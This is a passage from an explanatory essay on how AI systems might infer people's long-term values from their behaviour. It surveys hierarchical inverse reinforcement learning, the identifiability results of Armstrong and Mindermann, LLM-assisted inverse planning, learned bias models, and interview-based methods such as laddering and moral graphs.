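The observer sees only the actions, and the same actions can come from different sequences of skills. To find how probable the actions are under a reward function θ, the observer has to add up all the sequences that fit:

P(actions | θ) = sum over all fitting sequences of [P(sequence | θ) × P(actions | sequence)]

The first factor is the product of the person's choice probabilities. The second is 1 if every skill always runs the same way, and less than 1 otherwise.

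Suppose a driver moves north twice and then west. He can choose single moves or a skill called "take the bypass", which consists of two moves north and can start only where he began. He therefore either made three single moves or took the bypass and then moved west. Suppose that under some reward function he picks a single move north with probability 0.2 each time, the bypass with probability 0.5, and the move west with probability 0.5. The three single moves then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the bypass followed by the move west has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The bypass sequence accounts for nearly all of the total probability of 0.27. An observer who doesn't know about this skill may find the two moves north puzzling and shift towards reward functions under which the driver enjoys that stretch of road.

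Cundy and Filan first tested the method on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 cells. The driver earns 20 for delivering a passenger, and loses 1 for each move and 10 for each failed attempt to pick up or drop off. Up to five cells are free to enter, perhaps because they have little traffic or because the driver likes them, and the observer must infer which. By the paper's count, this leaves about 6.7 million possible reward functions. The driver's skills lead to cells next to the landmarks where passengers wait, so they are useful but not optimal. As more trips came in, an observer who knew these skills stayed confident in the true reward function, while one who assumed that the driver chose each move separately became increasingly convinced that it was wrong.

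In a harder version, the observer knew only that the driver had up to three skills, each leading to one of 16 cells. After five trips, the method gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method. The driver was a simulation that planned the way the method assumes, so the result shows how much an observer loses by ignoring skills when people have them, but not whether people plan this way.

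The other experiment used real people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players start from one Wikipedia article and try to reach another in as few clicks as possible. The game assigns the target, so the right answer is known. After seeing the first few clicks, the observer had to tell the player's target from a random page that was equally far away, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding skills raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%. The best fit came with around 150 skills, each for navigating to a common page such as "United States" or "Europe". With skills, the observer was about as accurate as an earlier method that compared the text of the pages, but less accurate than the best hand-built features from the same earlier work. Cundy and Filan had already specified that players want to reach their target quickly, so the observer only had to infer which page it was.

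### What a hierarchy of plans leaves out

The hierarchy in Cundy and Filan's method is made up of plans, while the reward function is still a flat set of numbers. The skills describe only how a person goes about getting reward. Suppose the evening student has a Tuesday routine of leaving work early, catching a bus and going to class. An observer using the method could recognise the routine as one familiar plan and avoid concluding that the student likes buses. But the method would not help the observer tell whether the student attends for the sake of a career or to keep a commitment. Cundy and Filan chose a general reward function deliberately, arguing that it suits a wider variety of tasks and needs less expert knowledge than earlier work by Nakahashi and colleagues, which builds goals out of subgoals.

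To infer nested concerns, an observer would need a reward function with parts at several levels, and a description of which parts are means to others and which are instances of them. People choose means according to what they think will work, so the observer would have to infer beliefs too, as Evans and colleagues did with the restaurants. The observer would also have to estimate the weights and discount rates in the summary, and assume that the higher concerns stay much the same while plans vary. Under that assumption, the student's evenings, job applications and holidays could all provide evidence about one set of concerns.

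Each of these additions makes the model more realistic, but also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. This is a serious problem, because mathematical results on unknown planners show that behaviour can't determine both the planner and the reward function without further assumptions.

### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that the structure of people's values can make up for missing evidence about them. He would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. Even an observer who interpreted all his actions correctly would see evidence of only some of his values and would have to predict the rest. He calls this the value generalization problem. Comparing people with similar tastes is enough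 to recommend music, but he doubts it works for very personal situations or events that have never happened. The problem also grows with an AI system's abilities, because a system that can affect more outcomes has to infer how people value more of them.

His solution is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because it would threaten things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. In an appendix, he proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o:

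V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference the person expects o to make through a further outcome x. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 8%. The impact is then −8 − (−20) = 12. If she thought she was already immune, the impact would be 0. An ordinary IRL system might instead assign the reward to vaccination itself, which would leave no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu.

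The formula works well for estimating how much a person values a new means to a known end. An observer who knows how much Miriam wants to avoid flu, and what she believes about a new nasal spray, can estimate how much she would value the spray without seeing her choose it. De Font-Reaulx says that the inference also works in reverse, so if we see Miriam get a flu shot, we can infer first that she values being vaccinated and then that she values not having flu.

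This second inference is much weaker when the same action serves several ends. Miriam's 12 could come entirely from wanting to avoid flu. It could also come entirely from wanting to protect her elderly father, if his catching flu is worth −240 to her and she thinks her vaccination reduces his risk by 5 percentage points. Or her employer may require the vaccine, and she may want to keep a job that is worth 40 to her and that she thinks she would be 30 percentage points more likely to lose if she refused. Mixtures of the three motives could also give 12. Because the formula adds their contributions together, the observer can't recover them from the total.

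Other choices can help if they affect the ends differently. If Miriam stops getting vaccinated after her father moves abroad, he was probably part of the reason. In principle, three suitably different means could determine the value of three ends if the observer knew her beliefs and the exact overall value she placed on each means. But this works only if the means have no value in themselves. Otherwise each new means adds another unknown, r(o), because Miriam may hate needles but not mind sprays. With m means and n ends, there are m equations and m + n unknowns, so there are always n more unknowns than equations, however many means the observer adds.

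De Font-Reaulx assumes that being vaccinated has no intrinsic value, which is reasonable. The same assumption would be a bad one for evening classes, which people often enjoy. A Bayesian observer could make the weaker assumption that most means have little value of their own, and then favour a few ends that together explain many choices. This is probably the best hope for inferring ends from means. De Font-Reaulx doesn't report an experiment, so it is unclear how well the method would work on real people.

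Long-term ends are especially likely to share means. Money, qualifications and good health help with almost any plan for the next twenty years, so people with very different ambitions may behave alike for a long time. Their different aims lead them to choose differently in rarer decisions, such as which job to take. The formula also covers only causal relations, so it leaves out actions that are instances of an ideal, as when a student who wants to keep commitments goes to class.

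The scorpion example also depends on ends that the observer already knows. De Font-Reaulx relied on what people in general want and learned nothing from the behaviour of Macron's cousin. An AI system that reasoned this way would need similar knowledge of human ends before it started.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Large language models are an obvious source of that knowledge, since they learn from vast amounts of writing about people and their motives. Recent work combines them with Bayesian inverse planning, cognitive scientists' term for the general approach that Evans and colleagues used. Researchers used to write the set of possible goals by hand, which restricted the method to small, artificial problems.

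In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes and estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. They then combined the results using Bayes' rule. In one task, the diner leaves a room with an open Chinese restaurant, discovers that a Japanese restaurant further on is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The combined method gave a probability of 48.4% to the ranking that best explains this (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican), while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, the combined method gave this ranking 0.3%.

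In another of their tests, a simulated office worker made four choices about food. She chose Thai once, but the other three times she ate something other than her favourites because of illness, her location or what was available. When asked directly, the language model put 62.2% of its probability on hypotheses that she likes plain or comfort food, and only 4.7% on two of her true preferences, for Thai and Indian food. The combined method put 37.1% on those two. Taking her circumstances into account therefore largely corrected for her misleading choices, which is how this approach is meant to work. But the worker was herself a language model, and nothing in her situation resembled weakness of will. Someone who wants to eat well but orders chips every day, despite good alternatives on the menu, would be a harder case.

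In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also had the language model propose the structure of the planner. Their system starts with a minimal explanation of the person's latest action. If the result is too uncertain, the system adds variables, such as what the person believes or has seen, or looks further back in time. Across five sets of test questions about people's beliefs and goals, it averaged 80.93%, compared with 63.39% for GPT-4o alone. A version with hand-specified structures scored 82.68%, so automating this step lowered the score only slightly. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might benefit less from such a system.

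The way the system chooses a structure could cause problems for value learning. It scores each structure by how certain the resulting answer is, minus a penalty for complexity. This makes sense for test questions with one right answer. But the viewer's log fits both a preference for videos and a repeated lapse, and a system that keeps adjusting its model until the answer is certain might settle on one of them for no good reason. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model can misjudge likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. Explanations that involve long-term concerns are often similar. For example, a person might want a successful career, or might want other people to think they have one.

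Language models can also fail to favour any goal over the others. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes examples in which a model is given one move in a block-stacking task and assigns every candidate goal the same likelihood. That may be right if the move is uninformative, but in another example the model generates reasoning about how to shorten the list of goals and then selects all of them.

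One way to limit such failures is to give the language model a smaller role. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (September 2026) keeps the planner's structure fixed and has a language model generate and evaluate its components. The framework treats actions as something two people do together, and can infer their relationship as well as their goals. This could matter for the student, who might go to class mainly because a friend does. Work on inverse planning is becoming more realistic, but these systems infer what someone is trying to do in a particular situation, and none of the tests described here covers what a person wants from the next ten years.

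### The cost of considering every explanation

A richer model also takes more computation. Cundy and Filan acknowledge that the number of skill sequences that fit a record can grow exponentially. If any run of consecutive actions could be a skill, there are 512 ways to divide up 10 actions, over 500,000 ways to divide up 20, and about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide up 100. Their procedure lists every sequence that fits, which would be impractical for a day of ordinary life. They consider dropping unlikely sequences, but warn that this requires great confidence in the model of human behaviour.

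The problem is less serious when the set of skills is known, because an observer can then compute the sum over all 6 × 10²⁹ divisions without listing them. In the model, a person's next choice depends only on their current state, so the observer can calculate the total probability of reaching each point in the record once and reuse it for everything that follows. A record of 100 actions contains only 5,050 runs of consecutive actions, and the observer goes through these for each skill.

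The bigger difficulty is that the observer doesn't know the person's skills or goals. The taxi experiment had only about 700 possible sets of skills. With 150 candidate skills, about as many as the best Wikispeedia model used, the number of possible sets is 2¹⁵⁰, or more than 10⁴⁵. Cundy and Filan say their method won't scale to this many sets.

The most promising reply is that an observer can get by with a few good guesses, as people seem to. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which players watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess which word they are spelling. Each round had between 145 and 807 possible English words. The paper's method generates words that would complete the stack, then discards any that don't fit the person's actions. For example, a stack reading "ink" could become "pink", but if the person then puts a T on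 top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely because they would have to take the T off again to use the P.

For comparison, 100 people also guessed the words, each playing 8 of 16 rounds. The method's guesses were most similar to theirs when it kept only two candidates at a time, scoring 0.35 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. An exact calculation over every possible word scored 0.31, and groups of people scored 0.44 when compared with each other. The method was about as accurate as the exact calculation and used a fraction of the computation. It depended on good suggestions, however, and the average probability it gave to the right word fell from 0.153 to 0.115 when it completed a random stack instead of focusing on the blocks the person had just moved.

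Language models can make suggestions in less restricted settings, and recent systems also use them to replace the calculations that take the most computing power. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) adds up evidence for each goal over many steps, with a language model approximating how likely each action is. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (August 2026), a robot has to work out what its human partner is trying to build. A language model predicts what the partner would do under each candidate goal, so the robot doesn't have to compute an optimal plan for each goal. Discarding unlikely hypotheses early also reduces computation. Without this step, Zhang and colleagues' system was about as accurate but used 53% more tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes).

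These savings all come from leaving things out, so Cundy and Filan's warning still applies. Bayes' rule can only compare the hypotheses it is given, so it can't identify a value that nobody has proposed, however well that value explains the behaviour. Gelpí and colleagues caution that language models may suggest biased or stereotyped hypotheses. An assistant that relied on such suggestions would probably do well with common motives and badly with unusual ones, such as a determination never to sell a grandmother's piano. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method partly addresses this by proposing new hypotheses after every action, which can include ones missing at first. But some action has to suggest the missing hypothesis, and the piano's owner may go decades without taking one that does.

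## The view that choices alone can never settle what a person values

Every choice depends on both what a person wants and how they decide, but an observer sees only the choice. On this view, behaviour alone can't reveal what a person values, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't tell us what either number is. Evans and colleagues, like Cundy and Filan, got around the problem by deciding in advance which planners, or models of how people decide, to consider. Critics accept that a better planner leads to better inferences, but argue that no amount of behaviour can show which planner is better.

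### Pairs of planner and reward

The best-known version of the argument is a mathematical result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that maps any reward function to a policy. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add no information.

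Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy π. This planner produces the viewer's late nights whether the reward function favours sleep, penalises it or is zero everywhere.

A planner like that is hardly a theory of how people decide, so it is natural to reply that an observer should prefer simpler explanations. Scientists do this all the time. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and they usually pick a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity doesn't help here. They start with three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy at all:

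| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the viewer actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep the videos coming until 2 a.m. |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the viewer actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop the viewer from doing whatever they were about to do |
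| Indifferent: does what the viewer does, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing in particular, since all outcomes score the same |

They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying p to R produces the policy and takes only one short instruction. But the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. The indifferent planner is the policy with an instruction to ignore the reward, and the perfect planner's reward function is the policy with an instruction to give 1 for a match. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be.

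A sensible account of a person's choices has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes information beyond the choices themselves. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to specify the size of many such effects. People also disagree about which behaviour to excuse as a mistake. Another study found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways.

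Suppose the extra information takes 50 bits. Under the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, so a degenerate pair starts out about 10¹⁵ times more probable than the sensible one. Both predict every action perfectly, so no observation will change that ratio.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, and the two minus signs barely lengthen the program. The same behaviour therefore fits a viewer who wants to sleep and sometimes fails, or one who wants to be exhausted and usually fails. An assistant that chose the wrong explanation would work against everything the viewer wants.

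### What the result assumes and leaves open

The argument depends on the programming language being reasonable, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. There is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable", though the operations involved are short in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would probably allow hybrids, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and perfect in the rest.

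They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Part of their case is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for separating wants from errors. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair can't be much simpler than the degenerate pairs, because no pair that fits the behaviour is. They would then be about equally simple, and an observer would still need some other reason to choose between them.

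The result applies to an observer who assumes nothing beyond simplicity, so it also doesn't show that values are impossible to learn. People evidently assume more, because they judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient.

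The theorem is also limited to behaviour, and an observer who could see how a person reached a decision might infer more about their values. In an example from an appendix, Alice is playing poker and calls a confident bet from Bob. She might want his money and call because her cards are probably better, or she might want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence convinces her that he has the better hand. The two motives have exactly opposite reward functions and produce the same action, but they require different calculations, one about the cards and one about Bob's manner. Seeing the calculation would reveal her motive only if the observer knew what each part of it represented, which is hard to work out when the calculation takes place in a brain.

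### What a correct planner still leaves open

Even an observer with the right planner can't fully recover a reward function from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result, which is that the reward is identifiable only up to a "potential". A potential Φ gives a number to each state, and we can use it to turn one reward function into another:

R′ = R + γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

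The person gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so no plan gets better or worse compared with the others.

This matters for nested concerns, because a potential can move reward from an end to the means. Suppose someone needs two more driving lessons to get a licence, and γ is 0.9 per lesson. Under R, the lessons are worth nothing in themselves and the licence, which comes with the second lesson, is worth 10. Let Φ be 5 for the state between the lessons and 0 elsewhere. Under R′, the first lesson is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second, including the licence, is worth 10 − 5 = 5. R′ also includes a penalty of 0.5 for each period in which the learner puts off the second lesson. The discounted total for taking both lessons without delay is 9 under both R and R′. A person who wants only the licence therefore behaves the same as one who finds some value in every lesson. To tell them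 apart, an observer would have to see how they responded to an offer of the licence without the lessons.

Economists and machine learning researchers use a convention to select one of the reward functions that fit a person's choices. This works for predicting behaviour in the same environment, but the convention isn't evidence about what the person values. If the observer is also unsure about the person's beliefs and how much they discount the future, even more explanations fit the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices don't determine a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and discount factor without further restrictions.

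Models of more realistic planners have similar limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models people who ration their attention because it is costly, and its method produces a set of possible preferences and attention costs instead of a single answer. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the observed person is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer knows only that this person will eventually do about as well as possible, the observer can infer the person's favourite action in each state but nothing general about how they rank the rest. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gives stronger guarantees, but the paper acknowledges that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of how good each action is.

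### Why better prediction doesn't solve the problem

In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks researchers have made very little progress on the general case.

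Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model of the viewer would imitate everything they do, including their late nights. A system meant to do better than theViewer has to disregard some of their behaviour, and only a model of their errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair" rather than "an afterthought", can specify which parts.

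He expects such a model to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. Existing models mostly add random noise to good decisions, whereas real decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped. He thinks any principled answer to what the brain is optimising is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for. Cognitive science might also show that the question was badly defined.

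Christiano thinks the problem is manageable in narrow domains such as driving across town, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company. By the same reasoning, what someone wants for dinner tonight should be easier to infer than what kind of life they want, since nobody has a simple model of the mistakes people make over decades. But he may be too pessimistic about partial solutions. An assistant that could recognise one kind of lapse would have a reason to dim the lights at midnight, even if it couldn't work out what a perfectly rational version of the viewer would do.

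### Long plans in short records

A further problem with inferring long-term concerns is that people often do a long series of unpleasant things for the sake of something much later, and an observer with a short record sees only the unpleasant part. Steinhardt and Evans discuss this problem in a 2017 essay on misspecified models. A model is misspecified if the truth isn't among the possibilities it allows.

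Most available data consists of short records of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with election polls that question a different sample each time. If support for a candidate rises by 2 points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Similarly, two people who act differently today could have different plans, or be at different stages of the same plan. Some internet companies have records of individual users over many years, but with systematic gaps. A company might know that someone read course notes every evening but have no record of the exam or the internship it led to.

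A longer record doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal can predict all 100, but small errors on the other days may outweigh its advantage on the last. For example, if the first model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, it gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. If the second model gives each day's actual action a probability of only 0.94, it gives the record a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021. The wrong model fits nearly twice as well, and the last day would matter even less in a longer plan.

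One could object that a person working towards a goal does boring tasks in a distinctive way, so a model that included the goal would predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but point out that a similar expectation failed in language modelling, where models that used the tree structure of grammar did worse than ones that treated text as a plain sequence. A model in which the person simply loves boring work would also wrongly predict that they would ignore a shortcut to the goal, and an assistant using that model might not mention it.

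A simulation in the essay shows how an observer with the wrong model of a person's planning can misinterpret delay. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. An observer who assumes that she is rational apart from random error is very confident after six days that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she does it, the observer attributes the whole sequence to randomness and returns roughly to its initial beliefs. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

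Shah, who republished the essay, comments correctly that the worry about short records would disappear if an observer had a person's entire policy, but another of the essay's examples would remain a problem. Bob smokes, and would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would inevitably start again. Unlike the smoker in Evans and colleagues' earlier paper, he takes no precautions that would reveal a wish not to smoke. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a huge range of hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think the theory may be false, and that people recognise this by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is difficult to turn into a formal assumption.

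### Learning the planner from data

If no one can write down a good model of human error, perhaps a system could learn one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network to model how a person plans. Their example is a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed the wrong bias could conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

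The researchers accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they added assumptions. Both versions of their system assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, because the mirror image also plans consistently. One version therefore also assumed that people are close to optimal, and its network began by learning to imitate an optimal planner. In the other version, the researchers told the system what the person wanted in some of the tasks, so that it could learn the person's biases there and use them to infer what the person wanted in the others.

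The tests used simulated people moving around small grids, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. Shah and colleagues measured the share of the available reward that a person would get from perfect planning based on the system's inferred rewards. Across 12 kinds of simulated person, the average was about 90% when the system was given some of the rewards, and about 86% when it assumed people acted near-optimally. The same network scored 80% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67% when it assumed perfect rationality.

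So learning the biases helped, but the neural network's imprecise planning lowered the score more than the learning raised it. With an exact planner and a simulated person who was optimal, the score was 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. An exact planner that wrongly assumed optimality still scored 96% or more for simulated people who discounted hyperbolically but made no random errors. For those who made random errors, its scores ranged from 9% to 92%, depending on their other biases. Better networks could presumably reduce the loss from imprecise planning.

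The most revealing test removed the near-optimal starting point. Acting on the rewards the system then learned earned only about 3% of the reward available. Yet it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves in new grids, compared with 64% with the starting point. The version that predicted people best was therefore almost useless for finding out what they wanted, as Christiano and the theorem would lead us to expect.

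The extra information in this approach is either a general assumption that people are nearly rational or a set of tasks in which somebody already knows what they want. Neither extends easily to abstract concerns. Researchers can tell a player what counts as winning a game, but they have no record of what people truly want from a career or family. People also get less practice at choosing careers than at choosing lunches, so it is riskier to assume that they choose careers nearly rationally. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, in which case what a system learned from someone's shopping might not apply to their plans for the next ten years. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still argues that methods which use only behaviour inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how wants lead to actions.

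### When mistakes are informative

Human error can also help an observer who understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and gave the observer a correct model of how each one made plans. Most of the biases, at some strength, made their rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

In the lunch example, a perfectly rational person who prefers salad orders it every time, whether they prefer it by 1 or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 orders it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer who knows β can work out the strength of the preference from the errors. Chan and colleagues' driving simulation had four possible settings for what the driver cared about, such as speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour gave almost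 no information about the setting. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake when they cared a lot about speed, and their behaviour gave about half of the information needed to identify the setting.

In Chan and colleagues' study, the observer starts with an assumption about the person's biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. An observer that knew the right kind of bias often did much better, even if it had the wrong strength. The people were all simulated, because the researchers couldn't have checked an inference about a real person's reward without first assuming which biases that person had.

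Short-sightedness can make near rewards easier to infer, but not distant ones. Someone who plans only three steps ahead acts the same way whatever lies beyond the third step, so even an observer with a perfect model of them can't learn anything about it from their behaviour. If part of the viewer's problem at midnight is that they aren't thinking about the next ten years at all, an assistant with a correct model of their planning would look for those concerns outside this behaviour.

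### Supplying the assumptions deliberately

Armstrong responds by deliberately building normative assumptions into the system. In his research agenda, he proposes constructing a person's utility function from "partial preferences". *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes a partial preference as a simple judgement that A is better than B, together with the mental model the person was using when they made it. The system sorts these judgements by meta-level, so that preferences about preferences rank above ordinary ones. It then combines them from the top down, revising its procedure after each level, until it has a single utility function over whole histories of the world.

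The viewer might hold several partial preferences. At midnight they think another video would be better than bed, and at breakfast they think it would have been better to sleep. They may also think that their breakfast judgements should count for more than their midnight ones. The system would start with this third preference and use it to weigh the other two, so the weighting, which the log doesn't show, would come from the viewer. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a division of labour in which people supply the assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis, and the AI system does most of the inferring.

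Of these proposals, Armstrong's comes closest to providing information about the upper levels of a person's concerns. But it gives priority to preferences about preferences, and a preference can be abstract without being about other preferences. Wanting to be a good parent, for example, is very abstract but is still an ordinary preference about how to live, so this priority doesn't determine how much it should count against wanting to rest tonight.

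The system would also have to find out what the partial preferences are. They exist in people's heads, so inferring them from behaviour would require another planner, with the same problem as before. The system could ask people instead, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They use this evidence to argue that a system can't simply rely on a person's own assessment of how rational they are. The evidence is just as much a problem for a proposal that builds values out of people's judgements about themselves.

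## The view that people should be asked what they endorse

An assistant that can't tell from a log why its user stays up until 2 a.m. could ask the next morning whether they would choose the same bedtime again, what they get from the late hours, and how the tiredness affects them. On this view, the best evidence of a person's values is reflective endorsement, meaning the person's approval of a value or outcome after thinking it over.

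The case for asking people is strongest for abstract concerns. A viewer's wish to be a good parent hardly shows in any one evening's choices, but they can state it in a sentence. They can also explain how it relates to their bedtime, perhaps because they snap at their children after five hours' sleep. And they can say that they meant to stop after one video and wish they had.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when people are asked what they value, because speaking is behaviour too, but the observer needs a different assumption. To interpret the remark, the assistant has to assume that people know roughly what they care about and report it fairly honestly, whereas interpreting the log requires a theory of the mistakes people make when they choose. The psychologists Bardi and Goodwin argue that people know what their values are, so researchers can measure values by asking people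 to rate them, though they add that values may often operate without the person's awareness.

Questions can also separate short-term and long-term values that a choice combines. Song and Jiang (2019), in *The Distinct Roles of Proximal and Distal Utility Values in Academic Behaviors*, distinguish between how useful students find something for their short-term goals and for their long-term goals. In two studies, the first with 598 Chinese students, the two kinds of usefulness predicted academic outcomes differently. The evening student's attendance record would show only the combined effect of the two.

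### Asking why, repeatedly

Consumer researchers use an interview technique called laddering to get from specific concerns to abstract ones. The interviewer asks what someone likes about a product and why that matters, then keeps asking why each answer matters until the person has no further reason to give. The answers tend to move from features of the product to what those features do for the person, and then to something the person values for its own sake.

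The technique works on other choices too. Suppose an interviewer asks the evening student why tonight's class matters. The student says that missing it would mean falling behind. The interviewer keeps asking why, and the student explains that they need to keep up to pass the course, want to pass so they can leave their job, and want to leave so they can do work that helps people. When the interviewer asks why helping people matters, the student says that it just does. The answers connect a short-term concern, attending one class, to a concern that may last for decades.

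But a ladder doesn't show whether each rung is a means to the next or part of it. Passing the course is a means to a new job, while helping people may be part of what the student considers a good life. The interviewer could find out more by asking whether the student would still go to class if they could get the new job without the course. A ladder also doesn't show how much each value matters. The student evidently cares about useful work, but we can't tell from the ladder how much sleep they would give up for it.

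A more basic worry is that people can nearly always produce a reason. A student who went to class out of habit, or because a friend was going, can still explain why education matters. Each further "why" requires a more general reason, and people can easily think of general reasons that sound admirable. So the reason at the top of a ladder may only be one the person would consider good, even if nothing like it affected the choice.

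### Values as what a person pays attention to

One way to reduce this problem is to ask people what they pay attention to when they choose, instead of asking for their reasons. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In the paper's example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend wants a place that is open and that allows for intimacy. Both are criteria, but only intimacy reflects something the person wants to honour. The paper defines a value as a set of such criteria that a person often uses together in a certain kind of choice. The person must also consider attending to them part of living well.

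This format separates different values that people call by the same name. Three people who say they value honesty might each look for something different: doubts about their own claim, phrasings that the listener could misunderstand, or a bodily sense that the words are true. Each set of criteria goes on its own "values card", with a title and a short summary.

A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 interviews each participant to produce a card. It usually starts by asking what they pay attention to when they make a choice based on the value. If they offer a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing it is meant to enable, much like one step of a ladder. If they are stuck, it can ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. It then checks that these criteria matter to the participant for their own sake, and the participant can edit the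 card until they are satisfied.

Participants also judge which of two values is wiser in a given context, because the cards alone don't show what to do when values conflict. One value is wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with further concerns. For example, a parent might move from making a child obey to helping the child see why homework matters, and decide that obedience had only been a means to that. GPT-4 writes stories about people who make such moves, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If a majority agree, the researchers draw an arrow from one value to the wiser one for that context. They call the values and arrows a moral graph.

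The moral graph summarises values differently from a weighted sum. With weights, obedience and understanding would both keep some influence on every decision, whereas in the graph the wiser value replaces the other within its context. This avoids estimating how much of one concern is worth how much of another, but it works only if somebody can find a value that takes proper account of both. It isn't obvious what that value would be for a tired student choosing between rest and a class.

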